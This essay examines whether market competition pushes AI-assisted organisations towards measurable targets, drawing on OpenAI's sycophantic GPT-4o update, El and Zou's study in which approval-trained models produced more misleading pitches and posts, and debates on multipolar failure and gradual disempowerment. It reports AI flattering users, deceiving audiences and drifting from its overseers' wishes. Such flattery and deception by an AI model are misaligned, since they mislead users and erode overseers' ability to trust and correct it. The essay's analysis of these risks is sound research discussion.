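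During training, OpenAI rated the model's replies on several signals, including whether they were correct, helpful and safe. The update added another, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

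OpenAI had several chances to notice the flattery before the release. Its automatic tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases specifically tracked flattery. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they couldn't support this with a number. OpenAI chose the favourable results over the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call". It began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

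In its first post on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it wanted ChatGPT to help people explore ideas and make decisions. In a passage quoted on its community forum, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its stated aim was to serve users' lasting interests, but the signal it added to training recorded whether they liked a single reply.

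OpenAI made this choice because it gave more weight to the trial results, which were measurable, clear and easy to defend, than to the testers' vague doubts. No investor had to force it to. The company also doesn't seem to have forgotten its real aim, since its own guidelines already discouraged flattery.

*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* includes a reaction from Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considered using thumbs-up data at all risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI kept using user feedback but promised to give more weight to human judgement. It said it would block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality even when trial results looked good, and that it gives significant weight to people's welfare.

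OpenAI corrected the mistake within days, which supports the optimists' view that developers can repair a bad proxy. But this mistake was unusually easy to catch, because the flattery was obvious to anyone who used the model. An update that gradually made people worse at thinking for themselves might also have earned good ratings, and a tester would probably not have noticed the problem in an afternoon.

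## Does competition favour those who choose measurable targets?

OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days, but a rival that cared only about ratings could have kept a similar model and perhaps won users from more careful companies. Competition might reward such choices throughout the economy. Even if most people would rather pursue something vaguer and better, those who pursue measurable targets may grow faster and end up making most of the important decisions. This is selection pressure, the tendency of competition to give some kinds of principal more resources than others, whatever anyone intends.

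### The argument in four steps

Picture two clinics with equally loyal assistants. Northside wants to treat more patients each day, while Southside wants its patients to stay well for life. The argument that competition favours Northside has four premises:

1. *Measurable targets bring faster gains.* Northside's assistant can change the booking system on Monday and see by Friday whether it helped. Southside's assistant may wait years to learn whether its advice kept anyone healthy.
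2. *Gains bring resources.* Insurers pay for each patient, so Northside earns more and opens new branches.
3. *Resources bring influence.* With forty branches, Northside trains most of the region's young doctors and advises the government on how to judge a clinic.
4. *Nothing offsets this.* Southside has no other advantage that would let it catch up.

If all four are true, most patients will eventually go to clinics like Northside, even though no patient, doctor or assistant chose that outcome. Northside's advantage can be small, as long as it lasts, because growth compounds. But the example depends on what insurers decide to pay for. If they paid clinics for each year that a patient stayed healthy, Southside might be the one opening branches.

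### What happens when models compete for approval

Today's models do better at research tasks that a computer can score, which supports the claim that measurable targets bring faster gains. But those tests did not involve competition for customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over an audience with sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about the news. The models wrote these using facts from real product descriptions, biographies and articles.

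For each item, a model wrote competing versions. GPT-4o mini then played 20 different people, who each chose a version and explained why. One training method taught the models to imitate the winning versions. Another, called text feedback, also taught them to predict what the audience would think. El and Zou then had each trained model compete with its original version on new items, and used GPT-4o to look for false or misleading claims. These are the results for text feedback:

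| Setting and model | Contests won against the original | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

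After training, misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to be truthful. In one pitch, a trained model invented the detail that a watch case was made of silicone. In a post about a bombing, another changed the reported death toll from "at least 78" to 80. Training also made election statements more populist and led the models to encourage unsafe behaviour slightly more often.

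El and Zou summarise the sales result as a 6.3 percent increase in sales alongside a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing. Those figures come from different training methods, and the "increase in sales" is how far the trained model's share of contests won exceeded 50 percent, in percentage points. With text feedback, Llama won 55.9 percent of its contests, while the share of its pitches that were misleading rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, or about three more per thousand. Even if each of those extra pitches had turned a loss into a win, they would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 points above half.

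Most of Llama's gain therefore probably came from something other than deception, such as livelier writing. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading for almost no gain. On social media, Llama won more engagement while making fewer false claims. In these experiments, dishonesty looks more like a side effect of pursuing approval than the main reason for success. A company that removed the false pitches might have lost very little.

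The simulated audience predicted people's first impressions well. When El and Zou showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, the participants preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent. But the participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy. They didn't pay for the watch case, find out that it wasn't silicone or warn their friends. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims. The study is good evidence that models can quickly get better at winning immediate approval, but it can't show whether a seller would still have those customers a year later.

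The trained models had also become less intent-aligned, because they ignored an instruction to tell the truth. The study shows how competition could weaken alignment, but both sides of this dispute assume that alignment holds. A loyal assistant would write an honest pitch for an honest seller. If the seller preferred a misleading one, the problem would be the seller's goal and what customers reward.

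### What markets select for

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian argued that we can explain which firms survive without assuming that anyone tries to maximise profit. Only firms that make money stay in business for long, whatever their owners intended. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Before long, only the cars on that road are still moving, and their drivers seem to have chosen wisely.

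This supports the selection argument, since nobody has to intend the result. But Alchian's firms only need to make a profit, not the largest possible one. Southside can survive if it covers its costs, though that gets harder if more efficient rivals push prices down. Survival also depends on the surroundings. If somebody moves the petrol to another road, different travellers keep going, even though none has changed course. In the same way, Southside would benefit if insurers started paying for health.

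AI would probably speed up this process, because assistants could test more strategies and copy a rival's successes sooner. But if every clinic copies Northside's booking system, Northside loses its advantage and patients everywhere wait less. So an organisation that makes faster progress on a measurable target may gain extra resources only for a short time.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that capital will move towards things people cannot yet measure, such as long-term research and goods whose value depends on status and human meaning. It also predicts large profits for those who can verify what is true or accept liability when something goes wrong. If so, measurable work might grow fastest in volume while vaguer work becomes more valuable. But the paper also warns of a "Hollow Economy", in which output looks high while people get little real benefit. Buyers may therefore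 pay more for things that can't be measured without actually getting them.

In *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied which investors survive when they trade with each other for a very long time. If everyone saves the same share of their wealth, the market favours investors who maximise the long-run growth rate of their wealth. Investors with other aims can lose out, even if they forecast correctly and act rationally.

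A betting game shows how maximising average wealth can make ruin likely. Suppose an event has a 60 percent chance of happening each year, and a bookmaker offers even odds. An investor who wants the highest average wealth next year should bet everything on the event, because this turns £100 into £120 on average. But the investor loses everything the first time the event doesn't happen, so the chance of having any money left after ten years is only 0.6 percent. An investor who instead bets 60 percent of their money on the event and 40 percent against it each year gains 20 percent when it happens and loses 20 percent when it doesn't. Their wealth typically grows by about 2 percent a year and never reaches zero.

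"The highest average wealth next year" is a fully measurable target, but it ruins almost everyone who pursues it. A capable assistant would warn its principal about this. If the principal insisted, an obedient assistant might still place the bets.

Blume and Easley later let investors choose how much to save, in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006). They assumed that investors could trade every kind of risk and that the economy's total resources stayed within fixed limits. Under these assumptions, investors' survival depended on how patient they were and how accurately they forecast, not on how much they disliked risk.

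Suppose one investor spends 4 percent of their wealth each year and another spends 2 percent. If both forecast equally well, the thriftier one gains about 2 percent a year on the other. But suppose they also bet on an event each year through the market, dividing their investments according to their own forecasts. If the event has a 60 percent chance and the thriftier investor thinks it has a 70 percent chance, that error costs that investor about 2.3 percent a year, which more than cancels the advantage from saving.

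This result doesn't depend on what anyone wants the money for. An investor saving to build a cathedral can do as well as one who only wants a larger balance, if they are equally patient and well informed. Good AI advice would probably make investors' forecasts more alike, since forecasts are easy to check once the event has happened. Differences in spending would then matter more, and people who want to live well now would slowly lose wealth share because they save less. The model is a poor guide where people can't trade every risk or invest in the same things, as when private AI companies accept money only from large investors.

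*Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, 1999) challenges the idea that competition favours profit-maximising firms. In its model, a firm's earnings vary by chance, its owner decides how much money to take out, and the firm fails if it runs out of assets. If the owner maximises the value of these withdrawals, counting earlier money as worth more, the firm eventually fails. Firms that keep more of their earnings have a chance of lasting forever. New firms keep entering, and after a long time almost all the survivors are firms that didn't maximise profit.

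For example, suppose a firm has £3 million and each year has a 60 percent chance of making £1 million and a 40 percent chance of losing £1 million. If its owner takes out everything above £3 million, three bad years in a row will ruin it, so it will eventually fail, after about 21 years on average. If the owner takes nothing out, the firm has about a 70 percent chance of never failing. An AI manager that raised the chance of a good year to 80 percent would extend the first firm's average life to 135 years, but the firm would still eventually fail.

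The owner of the failed firm may be happy, having spent the money or invested it elsewhere. Dutta and Radner's result is therefore bad for profit-maximising firms, but not necessarily for their owners. It doesn't show that markets favour vague goals either, because keeping money inside the firm helps it survive whether or not anyone ever benefits from that money.

### Why a company might stop serving its owners

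*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes an economy full of companies that keep growing without serving anyone. The story begins with software that recommends more profitable business decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work, and companies that don't use it start to fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction and other industries begin trading mostly with each other and form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

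Nearly everyone benefits at first, because goods are cheap and the workers who lose their jobs get generous retirement packages. But even the companies' own boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and courts see little harm in low prices. By the time people realise that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

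Critch also tells versions in which engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate instead of being replaced. These versions end the same way, because competition to produce more keeps pushing in the same direction. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. The others keep walking if one person wanders off, and it doesn't much matter who is in front.

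In the comments, Christiano asked why a company would maximise production if its AI systems were aligned with its shareholders. He argued that the company could compete as hard as any other and still give the shareholders the proceeds. If food and water were running out, AI working for the shareholders would try as hard to secure them as to build factories. An aligned chief executive would also explain the danger to the board.

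Critch replied that the board might already have given up those conversations. In his scenario, an automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down while its rivals speed up, so the board tells the AI to act without consulting it. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Each company's board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement.

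Critch argued that those who aim only to acquire more resources tend to outcompete those with other goals, such as helping people have good relationships with their children. Competitors can easily cooperate on simple aims like production, but find it harder to agree on how to protect human values.

Christiano didn't accept that the chief executive in this story was aligned. He considers an AI that keeps a board happy from day to day while drifting away from what its members really want to be a central example of misalignment. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and expects competition to make each board accept a little less of it. Under the definition of intent alignment, Christiano is right if the AI stops trying to serve the board. But if it keeps trying and misjudges what the board wants because nobody has time to answer its questions, it is still aligned, and Critch's worry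 remains.

How serious that worry is depends on how much time and work the meetings take. One commenter suggested that Critch imagined a small team checking the AI in a couple of days, while Christiano expected checks to need much more work as AI became more capable. A board that wants only revenue could give its instructions once and look at the accounts afterwards. Southside's board would have to discuss which treatments patients valued and whether patients would accept longer waits for better care. It would need more meetings, so giving them up would harm it more.

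Christiano also thought that pursuing human values would put people at only a slight disadvantage. Suppose most people save 99 percent of their income and one person saves 95 percent. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, this person's share of it would have fallen by about half. If each person's wealth grows at a rate proportional to their savings rate, the share falls by only about 31 percent. In an economy that rich, even a small share could give people a very good life.

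Critch replied with a story about two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A group in one of them starts putting efficiency first. The change is too gradual to alarm anyone, but it makes that culture more productive, so the other culture copies the group's methods to keep up. The efficient groups in both cultures then have similar aims and find it easy to work together, and eventually they take over.

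Christiano asked why the efficient group would pull ahead, and asked for an example of how the cooperation would work. Chinese and American manufacturers might both want to make more goods, but an American firm that freely shared its discoveries with Chinese competitors would lose money. Competition should therefore eliminate firms that give up profits to help other producers. Critch answered that two firms could make deals that benefited both, but people who want to protect human values can make such deals too. Critch did not clearly explain in this exchange why firms that want production for its own sake would cooperate better than their owners.

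Another commenter defended a more ordinary version of the worry, in which no AI develops an aim of its own. Companies try to raise their share price, which is a proxy for what investors want, and they can raise it at investors' expense. An investor may live near a factory that makes the company richer by poisoning the river, or own shares in two companies when one destroys the other. In both cases, the company's AI could be doing exactly what management asked.

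### Who keeps control when people's work is no longer needed

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the economy currently serves people reasonably well partly because it depends on them. A shopper can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and the shopper has money because somebody needs the shopper's work. Governments depend on people for taxes and soldiers, and even harmful ideologies have needed living followers to spread them.

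AI could remove these protections one at a time. Companies that insist on close human oversight would lose business to those that don't, and governments that rely on people might fall behind those that rely on machines. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people might stay rich while their share of influence falls, or might lose so much influence that they struggle to afford land, energy and food. Society could drift towards either outcome even if every AI followed its instructions.

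The strongest objections concern who owns the AI systems. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages may disappear, but points out that people will still own capital and that capable AI can invest it for them. Competition doesn't require anyone to give AI property of its own. An owner can tell an AI to make as much money as possible without supervision and still receive the profits. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them heavily. The paper therefore expects that power is likely to become concentrated among the few people who own capital or run governments and AI companies. It considers it about ten times less likely that every human loses power even though the technical problem of alignment has been solved.

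Defenders of the two positions debated a hypothetical contest between teams A and B. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B asks for the same thing, but with its human members staying in charge. A defender of the paper predicted that team A would win and its humans would lose control. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that team B's AI could gather power in exactly the same way, as long as its humans ultimately decided how to use the resources. Feeding everyone currently takes only about 1 percent of the world's economic output, and would take a smaller share in a richer economy.

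Another participant imagined two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. One employs a person for $5,000 and runs five AI workers with the rest, while the other runs ten AI workers. Investors would choose the second company. Greenblatt agreed that people might soon lose their jobs, but thought some of them could keep control. An investor who owns part of the company with ten AI workers benefits from it without working there.

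If Ruth owns little and clinics no longer need nurses, a loyal assistant can't give her back the bargaining power she had at work. A wealthy investor who, like Ruth, wants to flourish might gain influence without choosing a measurable goal in life, because the investor's companies would pursue revenue and the investor could decide later what to do with it. So resources may well bring influence, but the people who gain it don't need to have measurable goals themselves.

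*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models what happens when AI wants resources that people have. The AI's gains from trading with people fall to zero as it stops depending on them. An obedient AI wouldn't want those resources for itself, but its owners might. The paper accepts that solving alignment would move the problem from the machines to the people who control them. Someone in Ruth's position would then depend on the owners' goodwill, or on laws the owners couldn't easily change.

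*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also sets out the most convincing way that even the owners might lose control. Suppose about 20 leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs, and using AI that sometimes pursues its own aims is profitable. People who profit from this come to believe things that justify it, for example that nobody needs to worry about what happens in 20 years. They stop wanting assistants that tell them otherwise. Those who do worry start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks.

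In this story, competition gradually changes what people want, and no assistant can prevent that just by doing as they ask. But the AI systems are partly misaligned from the start, so the story doesn't quite describe the future that this dispute is about. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. If a social or economic crisis slowed that progress, the pressure to hand over control might ease before anyone had lost it for good.

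### When better but unmeasured work wins

The selection argument's weakest premise is that nothing offsets the advantage of measurable targets. Customers often care about qualities that no contract specifies. Patients may not be able to score a doctor's judgement, but they remember who caught an illness early and whom they trusted with bad news. If they recommend Southside to their friends, it can grow without having to measure good care with a number.

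Whether trust is enough depends on how likely people are to notice when they don't get what they hoped for. Suppose a clinic makes £100 a year from each patient, and could save £150 per patient once by rushing an important examination. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a patient who stays indefinitely is worth £1,000 in future profit. If a patient who noticed would leave, rushing the examination pays only when the chance of noticing is below 15 percent:

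- Gain from rushing: £150
- Expected loss: £1,000 × the chance that the patient notices and leaves

Reputation can protect things that are hard to measure but easy to notice, like kindness or careful work. It offers much less protection when harm takes decades to appear or people can't tell who caused it. For example, a clinic that slightly worsened its patients' health at seventy might never lose business because of it.

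Measurable targets can also fail by the standards of the people who choose them, as Wells Fargo's sales targets did. But intent-aligned assistants should make such failures rarer, which might remove one disadvantage that firms with measurable targets now face.

Competition may also be weaker than the argument assumes. One critic of Christiano's original essay points out that the biggest technology companies have large cash reserves, so they don't have to sacrifice everything else to survive. The critic also thinks economies grow mainly through innovation, which is hard to measure. A firm that only improves its existing metrics can lose to one that invents something those metrics don't cover.

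Good judgement can help a society grow faster, although the benefit may take a long time to appear. Suppose two towns are equally rich, and one spends enough on a flood wall to slow its growth by 1 percentage point a year. For 30 years the other town looks better managed, and it ends up about 35 percent richer. Then a flood destroys half of that town's wealth, leaving it with about two-thirds as much as its more careful neighbour. The wall's benefit comes too late if the faster-growing town has already bought its neighbour's land, or if the careful town's residents have voted out the council that built the wall.

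## Could aligned assistants help people resist that pressure?

Competition can't push people towards measurable targets forever if they notice the harm and decide to stop it. Aligned assistants could help them notice sooner and work out what to do. The shift towards these targets is much less worrying if people can still reverse it once they see it.

### A diet of vinegar

In the early 1950s, the mathematician George Dantzig needed to lose weight and decided to let a computer choose his meals using the simplex method. This method, which he had invented a few years earlier, finds the highest or lowest possible value of a quantity within fixed limits. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig optimized his personal diet problem* (2025) quotes his account.

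Dantzig limited himself to 1,500 calories a day and asked for the diet that would make him feel fullest. He couldn't measure fullness, so he used a proxy, the weight of each food minus the weight of the water in it. The first menu looked plausible except for 500 gallons of vinegar. His data listed vinegar as containing no water, so its full weight counted toward fullness.

Dantzig decided that vinegar wasn't a food and tried again. The next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He mixed four of them into a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements had no limit on salt, the doctor said that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig set a limit of three cubes, and the next menu included two pounds of bran. After he limited the bran, the menu included two pounds of molasses. His wife, Anne, then took over. She used some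 good ideas from the menus to plan her own diet for him, and he lost 22 pounds on it.

One critic of Christiano's original essay uses this story to argue that people try a new tool on everything, quickly learn where it fails, and stop using it there, usually before it causes much harm. The critic adds that people still care about love, honour and justice after decades of computing, although no program can calculate them.

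But Dantzig was unusually well placed to catch the mistakes, because he could read each menu before anyone cooked it and would eat the food himself. His colleague Ray Fulkerson thought this use of the method was strange, because they normally solved such problems "for others to follow, not for ourselves". By contrast, a foundation that pays schools according to test scores doesn't attend the lessons. People who replied to the critic also pointed out that early programs only made recommendations, while Christiano was describing AI that acts by itself and runs most of the economy.

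An intent-aligned assistant would have left out the vinegar because it would have known that Dantzig wanted a diet he could eat. It would be less reliable at catching a menu that looked sensible but slowly damaged his health, and Dantzig would be less likely to catch that too.

### Repairing a bad measure

There is a modest precedent for Shulman's hope that people would use fairly well-aligned AI to undo systems that maximise clicks. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) explains that the site had been recommending videos according to how many clicks they received, and compares this to suggesting a television programme because many people had briefly flipped past it. YouTube began to favour videos that people went on to watch, and later changed the system again to learn from viewers' feedback.

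YouTube changed the target of its recommendations without removing them. People who worry about permanent harm sometimes ask how hard it would be to ban social media. A ban would be very hard, but people rarely need to ban a system to correct its target.

The change also suited the company. In a later post about watch time, YouTube noted that its viewers watched over 4 billion hours of video a month, but that it had a lot of growing to do because the average household watched several hours of television a day. Watch time is a better proxy than clicks for whether people like a video, but it also counts the hours of someone who stays up until three in the morning and regrets it. A viewer's own assistant could serve them better by choosing one documentary and then suggesting they go to bed, because it would have no stake in the site's growth.

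Christiano adds that a majority doesn't have to copy a minority's harmful strategy, because it can stop the minority from using it. If most people in a region wanted unhurried medical care, they could set a minimum length for appointments. Northside would have to follow the rule too, so Southside would no longer lose ground by giving patients enough time. This works only if the majority notices the problem, agrees on a rule and acts while it can still enforce one. Shulman similarly thought that a world that people only partly control was unstable, because they would reverse the harm if they still could, and would probably lose almost all control of the future if they couldn't.

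### Five ways the drift could become permanent

Clarke describes five mechanisms that could stop people from correcting AI systems that pursue easily measured goals, and finds each of them at work in at least one of three historical cases:

| Mechanism | How it prevents a correction | Historical cases |
|---|---|---|
| Collective action problems | Anyone who changes course alone falls behind | Climate change, the spread of farming, the colonisation of New Zealand |
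| Regulatory capture | People who benefit from the system influence those who should restrain it | Climate change |
| Genuine ambiguity | People can't agree whether things are going badly | Climate change, the colonisation of New Zealand |
| Dependency | People can no longer manage without the system | The spread of farming |
| Opposition | Those who have gained power resist giving it back | The colonisation of New Zealand |

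New Zealand is the closest parallel. In 1769, only the Māori lived there. British traders then offered guns and metal tools, and later used them to buy land. Each chief had good reason to trade, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. Trade also made the Māori richer at first. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. By Clarke's figures, the British bought more than 30 percent of the country in 1848 for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Once the British were well established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. By 1872, the British had a large influence over the country's future.

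The muskets worked as their owners wanted and made each chief's tribe safer, but the chiefs together still lost much of their control over the country. A loyal adviser could have warned a chief about the long-term consequences of giving up land, but the chief would still have needed guns for as long as his neighbours had them.

### Which mechanisms survive alignment

AI systems would rarely oppose correction if they were intent-aligned. Clarke imagines an automated police service that tries to minimise complaints, so it gives better protection to people who don't file any. An aligned service would understand that the city wanted safety and would accept a correction. More general AI systems that weren't aligned might divide their opponents or cut funding for research into better goals, but an aligned system would have no reason to do either on its own behalf. People could still oppose a correction,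 and their assistants would help them, as the British case suggests.

Collective action problems can arise without misalignment. In Clarke's example, American police departments keep using software that is biased against people of colour because it is cheap and helps them meet their crime targets. A chief who stopped using it would risk a rise in reported crime, which could end their career. An honest assistant could explain the bias, but it couldn't reduce that risk.

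Shah questioned whether this was a mistake, since people might, on reflection, prefer biased software to biased officers if it meant less crime. Clarke agreed that this was possible but worried that early uses would set a precedent for more powerful systems. Their disagreement also shows how hard it can be to tell whether a correction is needed.

Regulatory capture doesn't require misaligned AI either, although assistants might weaken it. Clarke notes that Facebook spent $17 million lobbying the American government while regulators were trying to restrain the company. Suppose a new rule would cost a company $1 billion and be worth $20 to each of 100 million users. The users would gain $2 billion between them, but few would spend a weekend studying the rule for $20. If assistants could read it and draft responses that users approved in two minutes, many more might take part. The company's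 assistant would improve its lobbying too, but the company could already afford good lobbyists, so the users might gain more from assistants.

Ambiguity may be the hardest of the first three to deal with, because it is partly a problem of missing evidence. If waiting times fall and incomes rise, people who think things are going well can cite figures, while their opponents may have only a sense that doctors listen less or that public debate has become shallower. An honest assistant would say what the figures leave out, but it couldn't produce twenty years of records that nobody had kept. Misinformation could make this worse. Clarke suggests it doesn't have to convince anyone, as long as it distracts people trying to understand the problem.

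People are also more likely to notice a problem that develops quickly, but they have less time to fix it. Clarke thinks faster change would probably be worse overall, because institutions move slowly even when people are alarmed. One remedy is to describe early warning signs in advance. A town that wanted to become wiser could decide now to review its use of AI if fewer residents understood the council's decisions, or if councillors stopped changing their minds after hearing evidence. Its assistant could then check for these signs every year.

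The concern about dependency still partly applies if AI assistants are aligned. Shah considered dependency and opposition the main reasons to expect permanent harm, and alignment would leave dependency as the more serious of the two. Clarke compares advanced AI to electricity, which people would struggle to give up even if research showed that it was harming their future. But another researcher objected that this explains only why people might be stuck with AI, not why they would be stuck with a bad goal. People can keep using an obedient AI and tell it to do something else.

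That answer assumes that people still know what to ask for. Clarke expects that if AI replaced most doctors and lawyers, societies would close many medical and law schools to save money. Patients would still notice an unkind doctor, but few people could tell whether diagnoses had become careless. Early farmers faced a similar problem. Their populations grew too large to live by hunting and gathering, and they probably lost some of the skills it required. A loyal assistant could teach its user the missing skills, but the user would have to spend years learning something that nobody would pay for.

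Christiano has since said that misaligned power-seeking, in which AI systems pursue influence for their own ends, is the main way the problem would become permanent. He sees the remaining trouble with hard-to-measure goals as more of a missed opportunity, like the failures of an education system. The researcher who raised the objection about dependency also argues that collective action problems and ambiguity would be no worse in hundreds of years than they are now.

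These are good reasons to doubt that aligned AI would make the drift permanent, but even a temporary drift can have lasting effects. In the earlier example, two sides began with equal wealth, and the side that spent a fifth of its returns had only 29 percent of the total after 50 years. If people took that long to agree on a correction, they would make it from a much weaker position.

### When rivals want to slow down together

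AI companies became a test case for this kind of cooperation in 2026. In July, senior employees of several leading companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the government to support a worldwide effort to slow automated AI development. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow down together and improve safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day.

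Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the subscribers object to rivals using an agreement to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to any company slowing down by itself.

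A simple example shows why slowing down alone is so difficult. Suppose that two companies can each be careful or race, with these results for the company making the choice:

| | The rival is careful | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company is careful | 10 | 1 |
| The company races | 12 | 6 |

If both companies were careful, each would get 10 instead of 6. But each does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Even a company that is certain its rival will be careful can gain 2 by racing, so complete trust doesn't help.

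Now suppose racing brings a penalty of 3, which reduces its payoff to 9 against a careful rival and 3 against one that races. A company then does better by being careful if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful too. Assistants could help by checking each company's records and reporting any violations. With a penalty of 6, being careful would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

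Assistants are therefore most useful once some penalty exists. The lawsuit challenges the companies' right to agree among themselves to show restraint. Amodei had foreseen this problem and suggested the government issue a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. Altman answered that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to start the work. The subscribers accept that companies may ask Congress for rules or an exemption, but Fortune reported that President Trump had rejected calls for regulation.

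The law has good reason to distrust agreements between rivals, because companies that can agree to be careful can also agree to raise prices, and they may describe both as serving the public. The lead lawyer for the subscribers called the arrangements "self-serving" and said that leaving AI safety to them could be disastrous. But people can use the price of a subscription to estimate what a slower service would cost them, while the benefit of avoiding an accident is harder to measure.

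These companies also had some of the most capable AI in the world, and their leaders agreed publicly within a day, but they still asked for government help. One case over a few months can't show how rivals with better assistants would behave, but it suggests that cooperation can fail for reasons other than a lack of intelligence or good advice.

### Institutions that protect what people cannot measure

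Societies already have ways to protect aims that nobody can write into a precise contract. Fiduciary duty, for example, requires people such as trustees and lawyers to put their clients' interests first. The law doesn't have to define those interests in advance. If something goes wrong, a court can ask whether the trustee was loyal and took reasonable care.

A fiduciary duty could help Ruth if she used an assistant through a wellness app whose instructions overrode hers, because it would give the app's owner a legal reason to put her interests ahead of the time she spent using it. Courts would still struggle to decide whether she was flourishing, but they could examine whether the company had knowingly kept her awake to increase its revenue. Company directors have similar duties, often to their shareholders, so the same kind of law can strengthen measurable targets.

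Professional licensing provides the penalty that was missing from the example of the two companies. If a manager at Northside orders doctors to skip an important examination, the doctors can refuse and point out that they might lose their licences. Northside can't easily replace them, because their replacements would need licences too. The rule also applies to Southside, so neither clinic gains by breaking it. But licensing can protect established professionals from competition and raise prices. It would also need to change if AI did most of the work. An AI has no career to lose, so the penalty would have to fall on the company or person responsible for it.

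A non-profit has no owners to receive its profits. A non-profit clinic can still waste money or chase a misleading target, but if it saves money by rushing patients, nobody can legally collect the savings as a dividend. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that this makes non-profits attractive where customers can't easily judge what they are buying.

Nursing homes are a good example because residents may be too ill to judge their care or move elsewhere. Inspectors can count pressure sores, which are a sign of neglect, but few records show whether anyone sat with a frightened resident at night. A non-profit home can neglect that kind of care too, but it has no owner to keep the money saved.

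For-profit companies nevertheless run most nursing homes in the United States. Tax exemptions and donations have helped non-profits stay in the market. Loyal assistants could strengthen the non-profits' position by helping families compare homes, including by asking relatives of former residents about things that inspectors don't record. But these assistants could also help a for-profit home win over those relatives.
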